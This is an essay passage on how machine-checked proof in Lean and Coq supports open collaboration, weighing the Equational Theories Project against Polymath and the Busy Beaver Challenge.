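# Machine-checked proof as a basis for mass collaboration in mathematics and AI safety

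## Proof assistants and how mathematicians use them together

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. People write the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Well-known proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq), but the most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Writing mathematics in such a language, called formalization, was slow and laborious for a long time. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

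People took this trouble mainly for certainty. A second use has grown with Lean. If a program checks the proofs, the people who run a project can accept work from strangers. De Moura thinks this is what mathematicians like most about Lean. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he compares the mathematician in charge to a program manager, who lays out the structure of the work and leaves others to fill the gaps.

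### A statement and its proof

A theorem and its proof usually reach the reader together, in one paper, and the reader judges them together. Lean keeps them apart. Here is a very small theorem, that "p and q" implies "q and p", with its proof missing:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

The first line is the statement. The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, h is a name for the assumption that both hold, and the conclusion comes after the last single colon. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, and other theorems can already make use of this one, so a project can post the statement as an open task and carry on building above it. Later somebody fills the gap:

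```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The text of the statement is unchanged. The new second line pairs the right half of h with the left half, in that order. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) prove this fact in three styles and point out that Lean turns all three into the same underlying object, a "proof term".

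### What the kernel does

The kernel is the part of Lean that decides whether a proof term is valid. It is small, with about 8,000 lines of code in the standard version, according to Freer and Subramanian. Everything else (the editor, the search procedures, any connected AI system) only produces candidates for the kernel to check.

Lean checks proofs using types. Every expression has a type, which describes what kind of thing it is. The number 3, for instance, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. In the example, h has the type "p and q". Its right half has the type "q" and its left half has the type "p", so the pair has the type "q and p", which is the theorem's conclusion. If the contributor had kept the halves in their original order, the pair would have had the type "p and q" and Lean would have reported an error. The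 kernel checks a research proof the same way, by computing types and comparing them, even if the proof is many thousands of lines long.

This procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. A reader who trusts the kernel and has read the statement can use the theorem without trusting whoever wrote the proof, and without understanding the proof. But the reader also has to read the definitions that the statement relies on. If a project defined "odd" as "twice some whole number", the kernel would accept theorems about "odd" numbers that were actually about even numbers. The definitions and theorem statements that people must read for themselves before they can trust a result are its audited statements. A kernel can't check statement fidelity, which is whether these statements express what their authors meant. Kernels have also had occasional bugs.

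A proof that looks finished may rest on a lemma (a smaller result used on the way to a theorem) whose own proof is still `sorry`. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a hidden `sorry` shows up in that list. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter check for work from people who might be trying to cheat and for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The organisers write a "challenge" file in which every theorem has `sorry` for a proof. The contributor sends back a file with the proofs filled in, and a program named comparator confirms that the theorem statements and the definitions they use match exactly in both files, and that the proofs pass with no unauthorised axioms.

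### Mathlib and the pull request

Almost every formal proof builds on existing results. In October 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out to learn Lean by formalizing a ten-page paper of his own. He thought it might take a week, but it took nearly a month. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026) reports that the hard parts were easy to formalize but the trivial ones were not. For example, Tao had to find the lemma in Lean for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, which he could simply assert on paper.

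He looked for it in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib in 2017 from parts of Lean's own core library. By October 2026, by Hales's count, it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. It had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025 (van Doorn 2025, *2 million*). The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4 gives some idea of how much tedious work the contributors can coordinate. Lean 4 could not read code written for Lean 3, so from late 2022 the community moved roughly a million lines across by automatic translation and hand repair, at about a dozen files a day for ten months.

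*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), the source of that history, also notes that Mathlib is not the largest library of its kind. When the paper was written, Isabelle's archive had 4.8 million lines and Mizar's had 3.7 million. Mathlib's community prizes having a single library whose parts fit together, so that a result in one field can be used in any other.

Anyone may propose an addition to the library. The contributor changes a copy of the library and opens a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, asking the project to adopt the change. A set of automatic checks then runs, which software engineers call continuous integration. The checks rebuild the library with the change, which immediately shows whether it breaks someone else's proof. They also search for added axioms and run several dozen linters, small programs that flag bad style and likely mistakes, such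 as an assumption that the proof never uses.

People then review each contribution. According to Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), any member of the community can comment on a pull request, 32 experienced reviewers can recommend it, and 28 maintainers have the final say. Maintainers, in this and other projects, review contributions, set tasks and keep the code working. Baanen and colleagues explain that machine-checked proofs still need human review because there are usually several correct ways to set up a definition, and some are far more awkward than others for everybody who builds on them later. Newcomers also learn through review. Review creates a backlog, which stood at about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025. *MathlibPR* (2026) tests whether AI systems can predict which contributions the maintainers merged, using only contributions that pass the build.

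So even in Mathlib, the kernel has replaced only part of what a human reader does. It checks whether an unknown person's argument is right, which used to be the hardest part to delegate.

### The blueprint

Strangers can work on separate parts of a proof only if someone has divided it up. Lean projects usually do this with a blueprint, a document for human readers that splits a proof into lemmas, links each lemma to its Lean code and shows which ones are done. It normally includes a graph of which lemmas depend on which, so volunteers can see what they could work on.

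Tao's next project shows how a blueprint works in practice. In November 2023 he and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers whose pairwise sums coincide unusually often. Four days after they posted the paper, Tao asked for volunteers on a Lean chat forum to formalize it. Within a day Yaël Dillies, a doctoral student in Stockholm, had set up a rough blueprint in 13 sections. Tao kept the proof of each lemma to about five lines, where an ordinary paper might use 20, so that a person could do one without learning much of the rest. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 open lemmas for people to claim by replying. According to Rothgang, the formalization took three weeks.

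Tao wrote little of the code and did not have to check the proofs, but coordinating the PFR project kept him busy. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that he recorded by hand who had claimed which lemma, first come, first served, and who had given one back. It describes this work as time-consuming. The paper covers a later collaboration, which settled some 22 million small questions in algebra and automated much of this bookkeeping.

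### Working together without a checker

Most mathematical collaborations follow a traditional pattern, which Bolan and colleagues describe as a group of usually fewer than ten people, nearly all academics, who may know one another and share much of their background. They discuss the problem, solve parts of it separately, merge their drafts, check each other's work, and submit the result to a journal for peer review. All of them are responsible for the whole paper. This works when the collaborators trust each other and have little enough material to read, but neither condition holds with fifty contributors in different time zones. Mathematicians also cannot personally verify every published result they use, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck".

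The best-known attempt to open up the process predates Lean. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, proposed on his blog that anybody with anything to say about a research problem should say it there, in public. He called this the Polymath Project. In the essay, which Nielsen quotes at some length in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked about problems that do *not* split naturally into a vast number of subtasks. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) records that the participants' guidelines likewise aimed at a rapid exchange of informal ideas rather than parallel work on separate parts. Tao, who joined at once, instead recommended in a comment looking for problems that generate simpler sub-problems.

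The first project set out to find an elementary proof of a known theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem, and had a convincing outline after six weeks. Writing it up took closer to six months, partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of blog comments. The crowd was also smaller than Gowers might have hoped. Dozens of mathematicians contributed, but Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* found it a bit of a disappointment that the credit came down to six people, all professionals.

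Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade. The eighth, in 2013–14, is the best documented because its participants wrote down their recollections under their shared pen name, D.H.J. Polymath. They started from Yitang Zhang's new theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and tried to reduce that number. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) describes five loosely connected groups, each passing its improvements on to the next. They lowered the bound to 4,680 in about three months, and later to 246 with a new method from James Maynard.

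Participants checked all the work by hand. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist who prefers to go through every line slowly, found that he could serve as a kind of early referee. He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. Tao wrote that running the first phase took several months of his time. Hartnett and Bolan and colleagues both single out this weakness in the Polymath model. Anyone could comment, but people had to review and merge every contribution, and each additional participant could introduce more mistakes. Tao came to think that open collaboration would need some automatic way of checking contributions.

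I would be wrong to infer from this that checking was what held Polymath back in general.

By Polymath's own account, projects stalled because the ideas ran into mathematical obstacles and participants' attention drifted. A proof assistant would have solved neither problem. Participants in the prime-gaps project divided the work into manageable pieces without a formal language. Its first paper was 163 pages long, and no participant had to hold the whole argument in mind during the research.

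### Autoformalization and the question it sharpens

Until recently, people wrote nearly all formal proofs. In autoformalization, an AI system reads ordinary mathematical text, such as a paper, and writes the Lean code. Hales, who spent years formalizing proofs by hand, judges that autoformalization became practical in 2026. In September of that year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an autoformalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days.

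Now that both people and AI systems can supply proofs, it matters more to know what makes an open project work and whether the same arrangement could serve fields outside mathematics. Two candidates are the decision theory of agents that others can predict or copy, and guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for proving that an AI system meets a formal safety specification. Some people credit the proof checker for the success of open projects, because it lets strangers contribute without anyone having to vouch for them. Others think problem choice and organisation matter more, and that a well-divided problem with a capable organiser would attract good work even without a checker. Others expect AI agents to change who contributes, either by replacing volunteers or by equipping more people to take part. Many people who look after proof libraries think a verified proof is worth little unless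 somebody maintains it in a form that others can build on.

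## The case that machine checking lets strangers contribute: the Equational Theories Project

People who credit the proof checker for the success of open projects argue mainly that it reduces the work of reviewing contributions. When people have to check every contribution, as they did in Polymath, each new participant gives the others more to read as well as more help. With a proof assistant, checking a submission takes only some computer time, whoever sent it in. A wrong proof fails to compile and does no harm, so a project can accept submissions from people who are often wrong and from unreliable software.

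De Moura's comparison of the mathematician to a program manager depends on machine checking, because a manager who had to re-read every filled gap would soon hold everybody up. In a September 2025 talk, Tao argued that no one person or program can solve 22 million algebra problems, so people have to collaborate, and that people can't check that many solutions, so a machine has to. In the project's final report, Bolan and colleagues credit collaboration and Lean together with turning "partial and fallible contributions" into a complete and validated answer.

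The Equational Theories Project is the best evidence that machine checking lets strangers contribute. Most earlier open Lean projects formalized proofs that mathematicians already knew, but contributors to this one had to find the proofs. Terence Tao planned from the start to use Lean.

### The task

A magma is a set with one binary operation, written ◇, and no further rules. The integers form a magma under addition or under subtraction, and any multiplication table filled in at random also defines one. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law x◇y = y◇x or the associative law x◇(y◇z) = (x◇y)◇z.

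The project took every law that uses ◇ at most four times, counting both sides. It treated laws as the same if they differ only in their variable names or in which side comes first, and it dropped empty equations like x◇y = x◇y. This left 4,694 laws, numbered from E1 (x = x) upwards. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Order matters because one law can imply another without the reverse being true, so there were 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. An earlier survey of this kind had covered 60 laws.

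The idea for the project dates from July 2023, when a user of the question site MathOverflow asked how two such laws were related. Tao and Pace Nielsen answered a follow-up question, and Tao then suggested on social media that a graduate student might extend the resulting diagram. Some people found this interesting, but nobody volunteered. After the PFR formalization, he returned to the problem with a shared Lean repository and launched the project on 25 September 2024. More than fifty people contributed. This is some evidence that machine checking lets strangers contribute, but the comparison is not very clean, because Tao was now running the project himself and had a much better known example to point to.

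### Two cases worked by hand

The law x◇x = y◇z (E41) implies the law x◇y = z◇w (E46), which says that every product has the same value. To see this, take any four elements a, b, c and d. E41 holds for all choices of its variables, so it gives a◇a = a◇b, and it also gives a◇a = c◇d. Hence a◇b = c◇d, which is E46. In Lean, with both laws spelled out, the argument looks like this:

```lean
theorem Equation41_implies_Equation46 (G : Type*) [Magma G]
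    (h : ∀ x y z : G, x ◇ x = y ◇ z) :
    ∀ x y z w : G, x ◇ y = z ◇ w := by
  intro x y z w
  exact (h x x y).symm.trans (h x z w)
```

The last line makes the two substitutions, turns the first equation around and joins them.

The commutative law, on the other hand, does not imply the associative law. One magma that satisfies the first and breaks the second is enough to show this, and two elements suffice:

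| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

This is the logical operation NAND, or "not both". The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (0◇0)◇1 = 1◇1 = 0, while 0◇(0◇1) = 0◇1 = 1.

The same table also refutes other implications. It satisfies the commutative law, x = (x◇x)◇(x◇x) and x = (y◇x)◇(x◇(z◇y)), and it breaks the associative law, x = x◇x and E46. None of the three laws it satisfies can imply any of the three it breaks, so the table refutes nine implications. A program can test a table against all 4,694 laws and list those it satisfies and those it breaks. A table that satisfied 1,000 laws and broke the other 3,694 would refute nearly 3.7 million implications. The project added a command, `Facts`, to its Lean code to state a table's two lists as a single theorem.

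By a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff, every true implication has a proof made of finitely many substitutions, so a long enough search will find it, but a false implication may have no finite counterexample. No algorithm can decide every question of this type. For any given pair, people and programs therefore had to look for both a proof and a counterexample, with no guarantee that either search would end.

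### From 22 million questions to 600,000 theorems

Contributors wrote Lean theorems for only some of the 22 million implications, because most answers follow from others and compiling a theorem for each would have taken too long. Implication is transitive, so if law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C. It follows that if A implies B but not C, then B does not imply C. Other answers follow by duality. Reversing every product in a law gives its mirror image, and A implies B exactly when the mirror image of A implies the mirror image of B.

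| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ordered pairs, including each law with itself | 8,178,279 | 13,855,357 | 22,033,636 |
| Pairs of different laws | 8,173,585 | 13,855,357 | 22,028,942 |
| Results formalized directly in Lean | 10,657 | 586,925 | 597,582 |

So the direct theorems amount to 0.13% of the true implications and 4.2% of the false ones.

Most of the work was easier than the 22 million figure suggests. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which only a magma with a single element can satisfy. Every law holds in such a magma, so each of the 1,496 implies all 4,694. This gives about 7.02 million implications, or 86% of all true implications. For many of these laws, the equivalence to x = y is easy to see. In x = y◇z, for example, the right-hand side stays the same when x changes, so all elements must be equal. The equivalence is harder to see for others,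 such as x = (y◇x)◇((x◇z)◇z), for which all known proofs started from a computer search.

Contributors refuted most of the false implications just as quickly. They checked all 4.3 billion tables with two, three or four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time, and needed only 524 of them to refute 13,632,566 implications. That is 98.4% of the false implications, leaving 222,791 still to refute. (The project's report gives 96.3%, which does not fit its own totals.) By 16 October 2024, three weeks after the launch, only 362 answers were still unknown. Resolving those and formalizing everything took until 14 April 2025.

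### From a posted task to a merged proof

Unlike the PFR volunteers, the contributors had no finished paper to plan from, so they used the list of open pairs as their plan and the blueprint to record the methods they found.

Work usually began with a discussion on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. An organiser then posted a task on GitHub, and a contributor claimed it by commenting underneath. A script, rather than Tao, now recorded the claims and ensured that only one person held a task at a time. A contributor who got stuck could give the task back by commenting again.

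The contributor next opened a pull request, which set off the automatic checks. Lean compiled the whole project with the new code. A second program, lean4checker, ran the proofs through the kernel again, because Lean allows code to add statements to its working environment without the usual check. A third, lean4lean, checked them with a separately written kernel to guard against bugs in the standard one. The project also refused proofs that used axioms outside a short list or that relied on Lean's compiler, which is much larger and less thoroughly tested than the kernel. A maintainer then reviewed the request and merged it. Bolan and colleagues report that other large formalization projects, including the one on Fermat's Last Theorem, have since adopted this system.

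People could also help without writing any Lean. The Equational Theories Project kept "conjectured" results apart from proven ones in its repository, so people could use an unverified claim to guide their work without counting it as an answer. A web page called the Finite Magma Explorer let anyone type in a table and see which laws it satisfied. If the table settled an open question, the page gave instructions for submitting it.

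The report has 34 authors, including professors, doctoral students, a contributor from the University of Benin, an employee of an industrial software company and at least five people who describe themselves as unaffiliated. Some of the unaffiliated are well-known researchers, so the term does not imply amateurs. One late arrival brought a technique that the first participants hadn't known, a way of reducing expressions to a standard form so that two of them are equal under a law only if their standard forms match. The organisers could not have sought out that person, because they did not know which technique they lacked. By the cost argument, open participation should bring in contributions like this.

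### People, brute force and automated theorem provers

A typical advance began with one person settling one implication by hand. Someone else would then see that the same method should work elsewhere, write a program to try it on every unresolved implication, and convert the successes into Lean proofs. People also worked in the other direction, studying a computer's proof to find the idea in it.

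The project relied mainly on automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by themselves, to establish true implications. To prove that one law implies another, Vampire, the prover the project used most, starts from the assumptions that the first law holds and the second fails, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Mace4, a companion to the older prover Prover9, searches for finite tables that satisfy one law and break another.

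Automated theorem provers are complicated and can contain bugs, so the project did not accept their results without checking them. One prover, Vampire, can print the steps of a proof. Contributors wrote Lean versions of its basic steps and a script that turned each printed proof into a Lean file for the kernel to check. The argument for accepting work from strangers therefore applies to software too. A contributor who ran an unfamiliar prover with poorly chosen settings would probably lose an afternoon at worst.

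Many of the contributors were learning these tools as they went, and the report describes their mistakes. In Prover9, for instance, a misplaced bracket can change which part of a formula the words "for all x" apply to. Contributors made this error more than once, and it led to false proofs of the one implication that the project never settled. To turn such a proof into a Lean theorem about finite magmas, somebody would have had to prove the misstated assumption too.

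The project's later experience also shows that few of the true implications needed many contributors. Prover9 with its default settings can prove all the consequences of a law in at most a second, except for four laws that take somewhat longer. At that rate, proving all the true implications would take under an hour and a half, apart from those four laws, and an expert on such provers might have done it alone. Tao's premise that the task was beyond any one person or program therefore has to rest on a small part of the false implications.

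Language models contributed little in 2024–25. They helped write the code for the project's web pages and completed lines of Lean as people typed. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a full set of simplification rules for the law x◇y = x◇((y◇y)◇z). Contributors verified the rules formally, which settled every implication from that law. On most hard cases, the models suggested nothing the participants had not already thought of. One group had more success with a small neural network trained to guess whether an implication was true. It was right 99.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the time when trained on a thousandth of the data. Even the higher accuracy leaves about 66,000 wrong answers, and the network's output does not show which ones they are.

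### The cases that needed ideas

For the false implications that small tables could not refute, contributors often turned to arithmetic. Take the law x = y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y), which does not imply x = x◇x. The smallest magma that satisfies it and has more than one element has seven elements. Listing all tables of that size is hopeless, since there are already about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five. But suppose the elements are the numbers 0 to 10, with x◇y defined as x + 7y, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Then:

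- x◇y = x + 7y
- (x◇y)◇x = 8x + 7y
- ((x◇y)◇x)◇y = 8x + 14y, which leaves 8x + 3y
- y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y) = y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y, which leaves x

So the law holds, but x◇x = 8x, so 1◇1 is 8 instead of 1. A program can try thousands of such formulas in the time a person takes to think of one clever table.

Some refutations need an infinite magma, such as the one showing that E1648, x = (x◇y)◇((x◇y)◇y), does not imply E206, x = (x◇(x◇y))◇y. On the integers, let x◇x be x, and when y differs from x, let x◇y be the integer one step from x in the direction away from y. This operation satisfies E1648. If y is greater than x, for instance, then x◇y is x − 1 and (x◇y)◇y is x − 2, and one step from x − 1 away from x − 2 leads back to x. The operation does not satisfy E206. When x = 0 and y = 1, 0◇1 is −1, 0◇(−1) is 1, and 1◇1 is 1, but E206 would make the result 0.

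No finite table could have shown this, because E206 and E1648 are equivalent on finite magmas. If a finite magma satisfies E206, then for any y, every element x has the form "something ◇ y", so multiplying on the right by y reaches every element. Because the magma is finite, this multiplication also never sends two elements to the same place, so a final ◇y can be cancelled from both sides of an equation. Putting x◇y in place of x in E206 gives x◇y = ((x◇y)◇((x◇y)◇y))◇y, and cancelling the last ◇y leaves E1648. The other direction is similar.

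For harder cases, the contributors built infinite tables one entry at a time. They started with a few entries that already broke the second law and wrote rules for a partly filled table. They then had to prove that any finite partial table obeying the rules could take one more entry without breaking them, and that a completed table would satisfy the first law. The proof that the table could always grow splits into many small cases, and people kept overlooking some. Bolan and colleagues call checking it by hand highly error-prone, and report that the provers and the Lean formalization often exposed important gaps. Some gaps needed only a small repair, but others required changing the rules.

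The infinite constructions seem to me better support for the case for machine checking than the 22 million total. A short program can confirm, without a proof assistant, that a four-element table satisfies one law and breaks another. But the infinite constructions ran to many pages and came from people who often did not know one another, and a tired referee could easily have passed a faulty one. Lean checked these constructions, as Gergely Harcos had checked contributions to the prime-gaps project, so the work did not require someone with his patience.

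About two dozen of the refutations needed a construction of their own. The last and hardest was that x = (y◇y)◇((y◇x)◇y) (E1729) does not imply x = x◇((x◇x)◇(x◇x)) (E817). E1729 contains the square y◇y, so the contributors chose the set of squares first and built a magma on it. They then added further elements, decided what each one's square should be, and filled in the rest of the table in stages. Finding and formalizing the argument took several months. Several people wrote the Lean proof, which has just over 4,000 lines, and they revised the blueprint and the code together as they found problems.

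### What people still had to trust

A popular article described the project as "trustless", meaning it needed no central authority to verify contributions. Shreyas Srinivas, who designed the project's task system and co-wrote the report, disagrees. In Jose Brox's chat thread *Citations to the ETP* (2025), he points out that the project did have a central authority, namely the Lean kernel and the software that ran it on every pull request. He adds that his main lesson was to appoint plenty of maintainers who can review the work.

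He is right about the word, but his objection weakens the claim about strangers less, because a contributor who trusts the kernel and the shared machinery still doesn't need to trust the other contributors. The project was also lucky that its statements are easier to audit than those of most research problems. Each theorem is a claim that one short equation does or does not imply another, so a person who has read the definition of a magma and the two equations has read nearly everything that matters.

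Lean did not check all of the shared machinery. The largest unchecked part is the final assembly, in which programs outside Lean extend the 597,582 direct results to all 22 million pairs by transitivity and duality. It is therefore a slight overstatement to say that all 22 million implications were proved in Lean. No single Lean theorem states the whole answer, although the authors think one would be possible in principle. A bug in the assembly programs could report the wrong status for a great many pairs even if every Lean theorem were correct. The practical risk looks small, because the rules are simple and the project's website can show which Lean theorems support any given answer.

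As a second goal, the project asked which implications hold for finite magmas. It found 820 that are true for finite magmas but false in general, and settled all the others except one and its mirror image. The open question is whether x = y◇(x◇((y◇x)◇y)), or E677, implies x = ((x◇x)◇x)◇x, or E255. An infinite magma shows that the implication fails in general. When the project published its report in December 2025, its authors suspected that the implication fails for finite magmas too, but nobody had found a finite example. The construction that works for infinite magmas adds new elements without end, so it cannot give one, and the arithmetic formulas do not help either. *Equation 677*, a chapter of the project's blueprint, collects what the participants could prove, such as that multiplying on the left by a fixed element is always reversible in a finite magma that satisfies E677. In March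 2026 a footnote in *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) still listed the question as undetermined.

### Follow-on work

The participants began using their methods on related questions before the main project ended. Some looked for single laws that define groups, the basic structures of symmetry, when ◇ stands for division. The shortest such laws use the operation eight times, and there are about 298 million laws up to that length. Simple tests cut the list to 213 candidates. Prover9 showed that 179 define groups. Another 21 do so at least among finite magmas, and 13 remained undecided. As of December 2025 nobody had formalized these results in Lean, so accepting them requires trusting the programs and the people who ran them.

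*Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* applied the approach to quasigroups, magmas in which one can always divide. This problem was easier because every false implication had a finite counterexample that a program could find.

Bruno Le Floch, one of the project's authors, then studied semigroups, which are magmas whose operation is associative. Given associativity, 653 of the laws remain to be considered, and many of them become equivalent, leaving 122 distinct laws. In *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4*, Le Floch (2026) considered combinations of laws as well as single ones. He found that all the possible combinations produce 456 different theories, and worked out which of them imply which.

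Le Floch reused the project's converter from Vampire to Lean, and it caught a mistake in his Python code. When an early version of the code simplified a law by associativity, it could produce an equation that was not on the project's list and still look up a number for it. The code then reported that certain laws were equivalent when they were not. Le Floch noticed only when he tried to formalize those equivalences and could not. He was the paper's only author, so the checker was useful even without contributions from strangers. His formalization, like the original one, has no end-to-end theorem. He has put the counterexamples into Lean but has not yet used them there to prove that the 456 theories are all different.

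The 22 million answers have also become test material. In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis launched a competition at the SAIR Foundation, which Tao announced in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. Competitors tried to condense the knowledge needed to solve these problems into a short "cheat sheet" for guessing whether an implication is true. Tao hoped the best entries would highlight the most productive techniques, perhaps including some that apply to other kinds of mathematics. Several entries reached reasonable accuracy. But a guess is much weaker than a proof, and the second stage requires a Lean proof or disproof for each answer. Competitors in this stage may use Python code and modest language models.

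By 2026 a project in the same field was using a checker in much the same way, with hardly any human contributors. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, by Araújo, Hůla and colleagues, describes a catalogue of all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements. For each semigroup, the catalogue gives either a finite list of laws from which all its other laws follow, or a proof that no such list exists. Language-model agents wrote the proofs and the Lean kernel checked them. The researchers chose the targets, approved changes and restarted agents that had stalled, using about 1,100 prompts over three months.

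## The case that problem choice and organisation matter more than the checker

People who doubt that the proof checker explains most of the Equational Theories Project's success can point to the project's other advantages. Its question split into 22 million separate parts, a web page showed how many remained, and a Fields medallist announced the project on his blog. According to Bolan and colleagues, the organisers picked the problem partly because it suited crowds and computer tools. On this view, a crowd succeeds if its problem splits into many small parts, progress is visible, and a few skilled people run the project. A proof checker saves those people a lot of reading, but it can't make an unsuitable problem suitable.

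In slides from September 2025, Bolan and colleagues say large mathematical collaborations are rare because of high barriers to entry, the demand for complete rigour and ways of working that do not scale. A proof checker directly addresses the demand for rigour, but it only partly helps with scaling and probably raises the barrier to entry, since somebody has to learn the language.

Two days after the launch, Tao (2024) also wrote in *Thoughts and impressions thread*, a running log on the Lean chat forum, that crowds seemed well suited to projects with a huge number of independent pieces, each easy to understand and approachable by several methods. If those features matter most, an open project with the right problem should also work without a proof assistant. The Busy Beaver Challenge mostly ran without one for two years.

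### The Busy Beaver Challenge

A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and it is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a rule says what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it meets a combination that has no rule. Here is one with two states:

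| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| **B** | write 1, move left, go to A | no rule |

This machine halts on its sixth step if it starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts. No two-state machine that halts runs for more than six steps, so S(2) = 6. No program can compute S(n) for every n. Such a program could determine whether any given machine halts by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it had stopped, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all machines.

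In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is S(5), somebody had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rules, but most differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never reaches. The usual way to list the machines is to start with a machine that has no rules, run it until it needs one, and then branch into the possible choices. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

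Machines that halt are easy to deal with by running them. For the rest, contributors wrote "deciders", programs that analyse a machine and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Most deciders look for a set of situations that the machine cannot leave, and that includes the starting situation but no halting one. For example, if a machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros, and its rule for reading 0 in that state is to write 0, move right and stay in state A, it will move right forever. The set then needs only one member, "state A on a tape of zeros". No decider can work on every machine, but a good one removes a whole family of machines from the list.

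So the problem had the features Tao would later praise: each machine was a separate question, some were far harder than others, and everyone could watch the number of undecided machines fall.

Two people had already tried to determine the fifth Busy Beaver value largely alone. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, published a program that he said left only 43 machines undecided. It was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, which made the result hard for others to confirm. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have only 100 machines left undecided. In the collaboration's report, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues write that they know of no public copy of Hertel's code or of the 900 proofs he said he had done by hand.

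In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org, with a chat server, a wiki and a public database of machines to settle. Contributors could use any programming language, and they shared more than 20 collections of deciders. The project accepted a decider only if at least one other person had written an independent version that gave matching results, and somebody had supplied a proof of correctness in ordinary mathematical prose. Most participants had no academic affiliation, most had never met, and some were anonymous.

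Strangers built on each other's work for two years without a proof assistant, although a second person had to write each decider again. This seems to refute the strongest claim for proof assistants, that strangers can't collaborate this way without one.

### What the Coq proof added

In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq (now Rocq). The first version left 82 machines undecided and the second left one. The third was complete. It made the database and the validation process obsolete, because Coq now listed the machines itself and checked the deciders.

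Blanchard and colleagues report that almost all of the previous two years' collaborative work went into this proof, and that mxdys contributed many original ideas without which even an informal proof would have been much more complicated. mxdys therefore finished mathematics that the crowd had left incomplete, as well as writing the formal proof in Coq.

Coq did supply some things that reproduction could not, including an assurance that nobody had missed a machine. Two programmers can make the same mistake when listing 181 million cases, and a missing branch leaves no visible trace. Before the release, the collaborators generally thought that running the whole list inside a proof assistant would take too much computing, and they expected to trust an outside list. But the first full version took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop.

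Coq also covered the thirteen machines that no decider could resolve, each of which needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another, Skelet #17, was the last to be solved. It has its own research article, and its Coq proof runs to almost 7,000 lines. Reproduction helps much less here because a long argument about a single machine, unlike a program, has no output to compare, so somebody has to read it.

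Coq also reduced how much readers had to take on trust. When Allen Brady proved in 1983 that S(4) = 107, he examined the last undecided machines on long printouts and reported that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction that none of these machines will ever stop". For S(5), a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the main statement and its definitions, so the author of the other 27,000 lines can stay anonymous. Coq experts still joined the team after the release to review the proof and check that it did not exploit a bug in Coq.

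The comparison has a flaw, because contributors did use some formal methods in the first two years. Nathan Fenner verified some deciders in 2022 with Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Maja Kądziołka soon began verifying deciders in Coq and, with Jason Yuen, proved 12 of the 13 stubborn cases in Coq too. This work was unplanned and came from individual contributors' tastes, which the open-language policy allowed for.

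The timing arguably supports organisation more than the checker as the explanation. Coq's development began in 1989, so it was available when Georgiev wrote his program. But there was no crowd and no proof of S(5) until Stérin gave people a website, a list and a place to talk, and then the proof took two years. Computers also became much faster in the meantime, so the platform doesn't explain all of the progress.

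### The same checker with different problems

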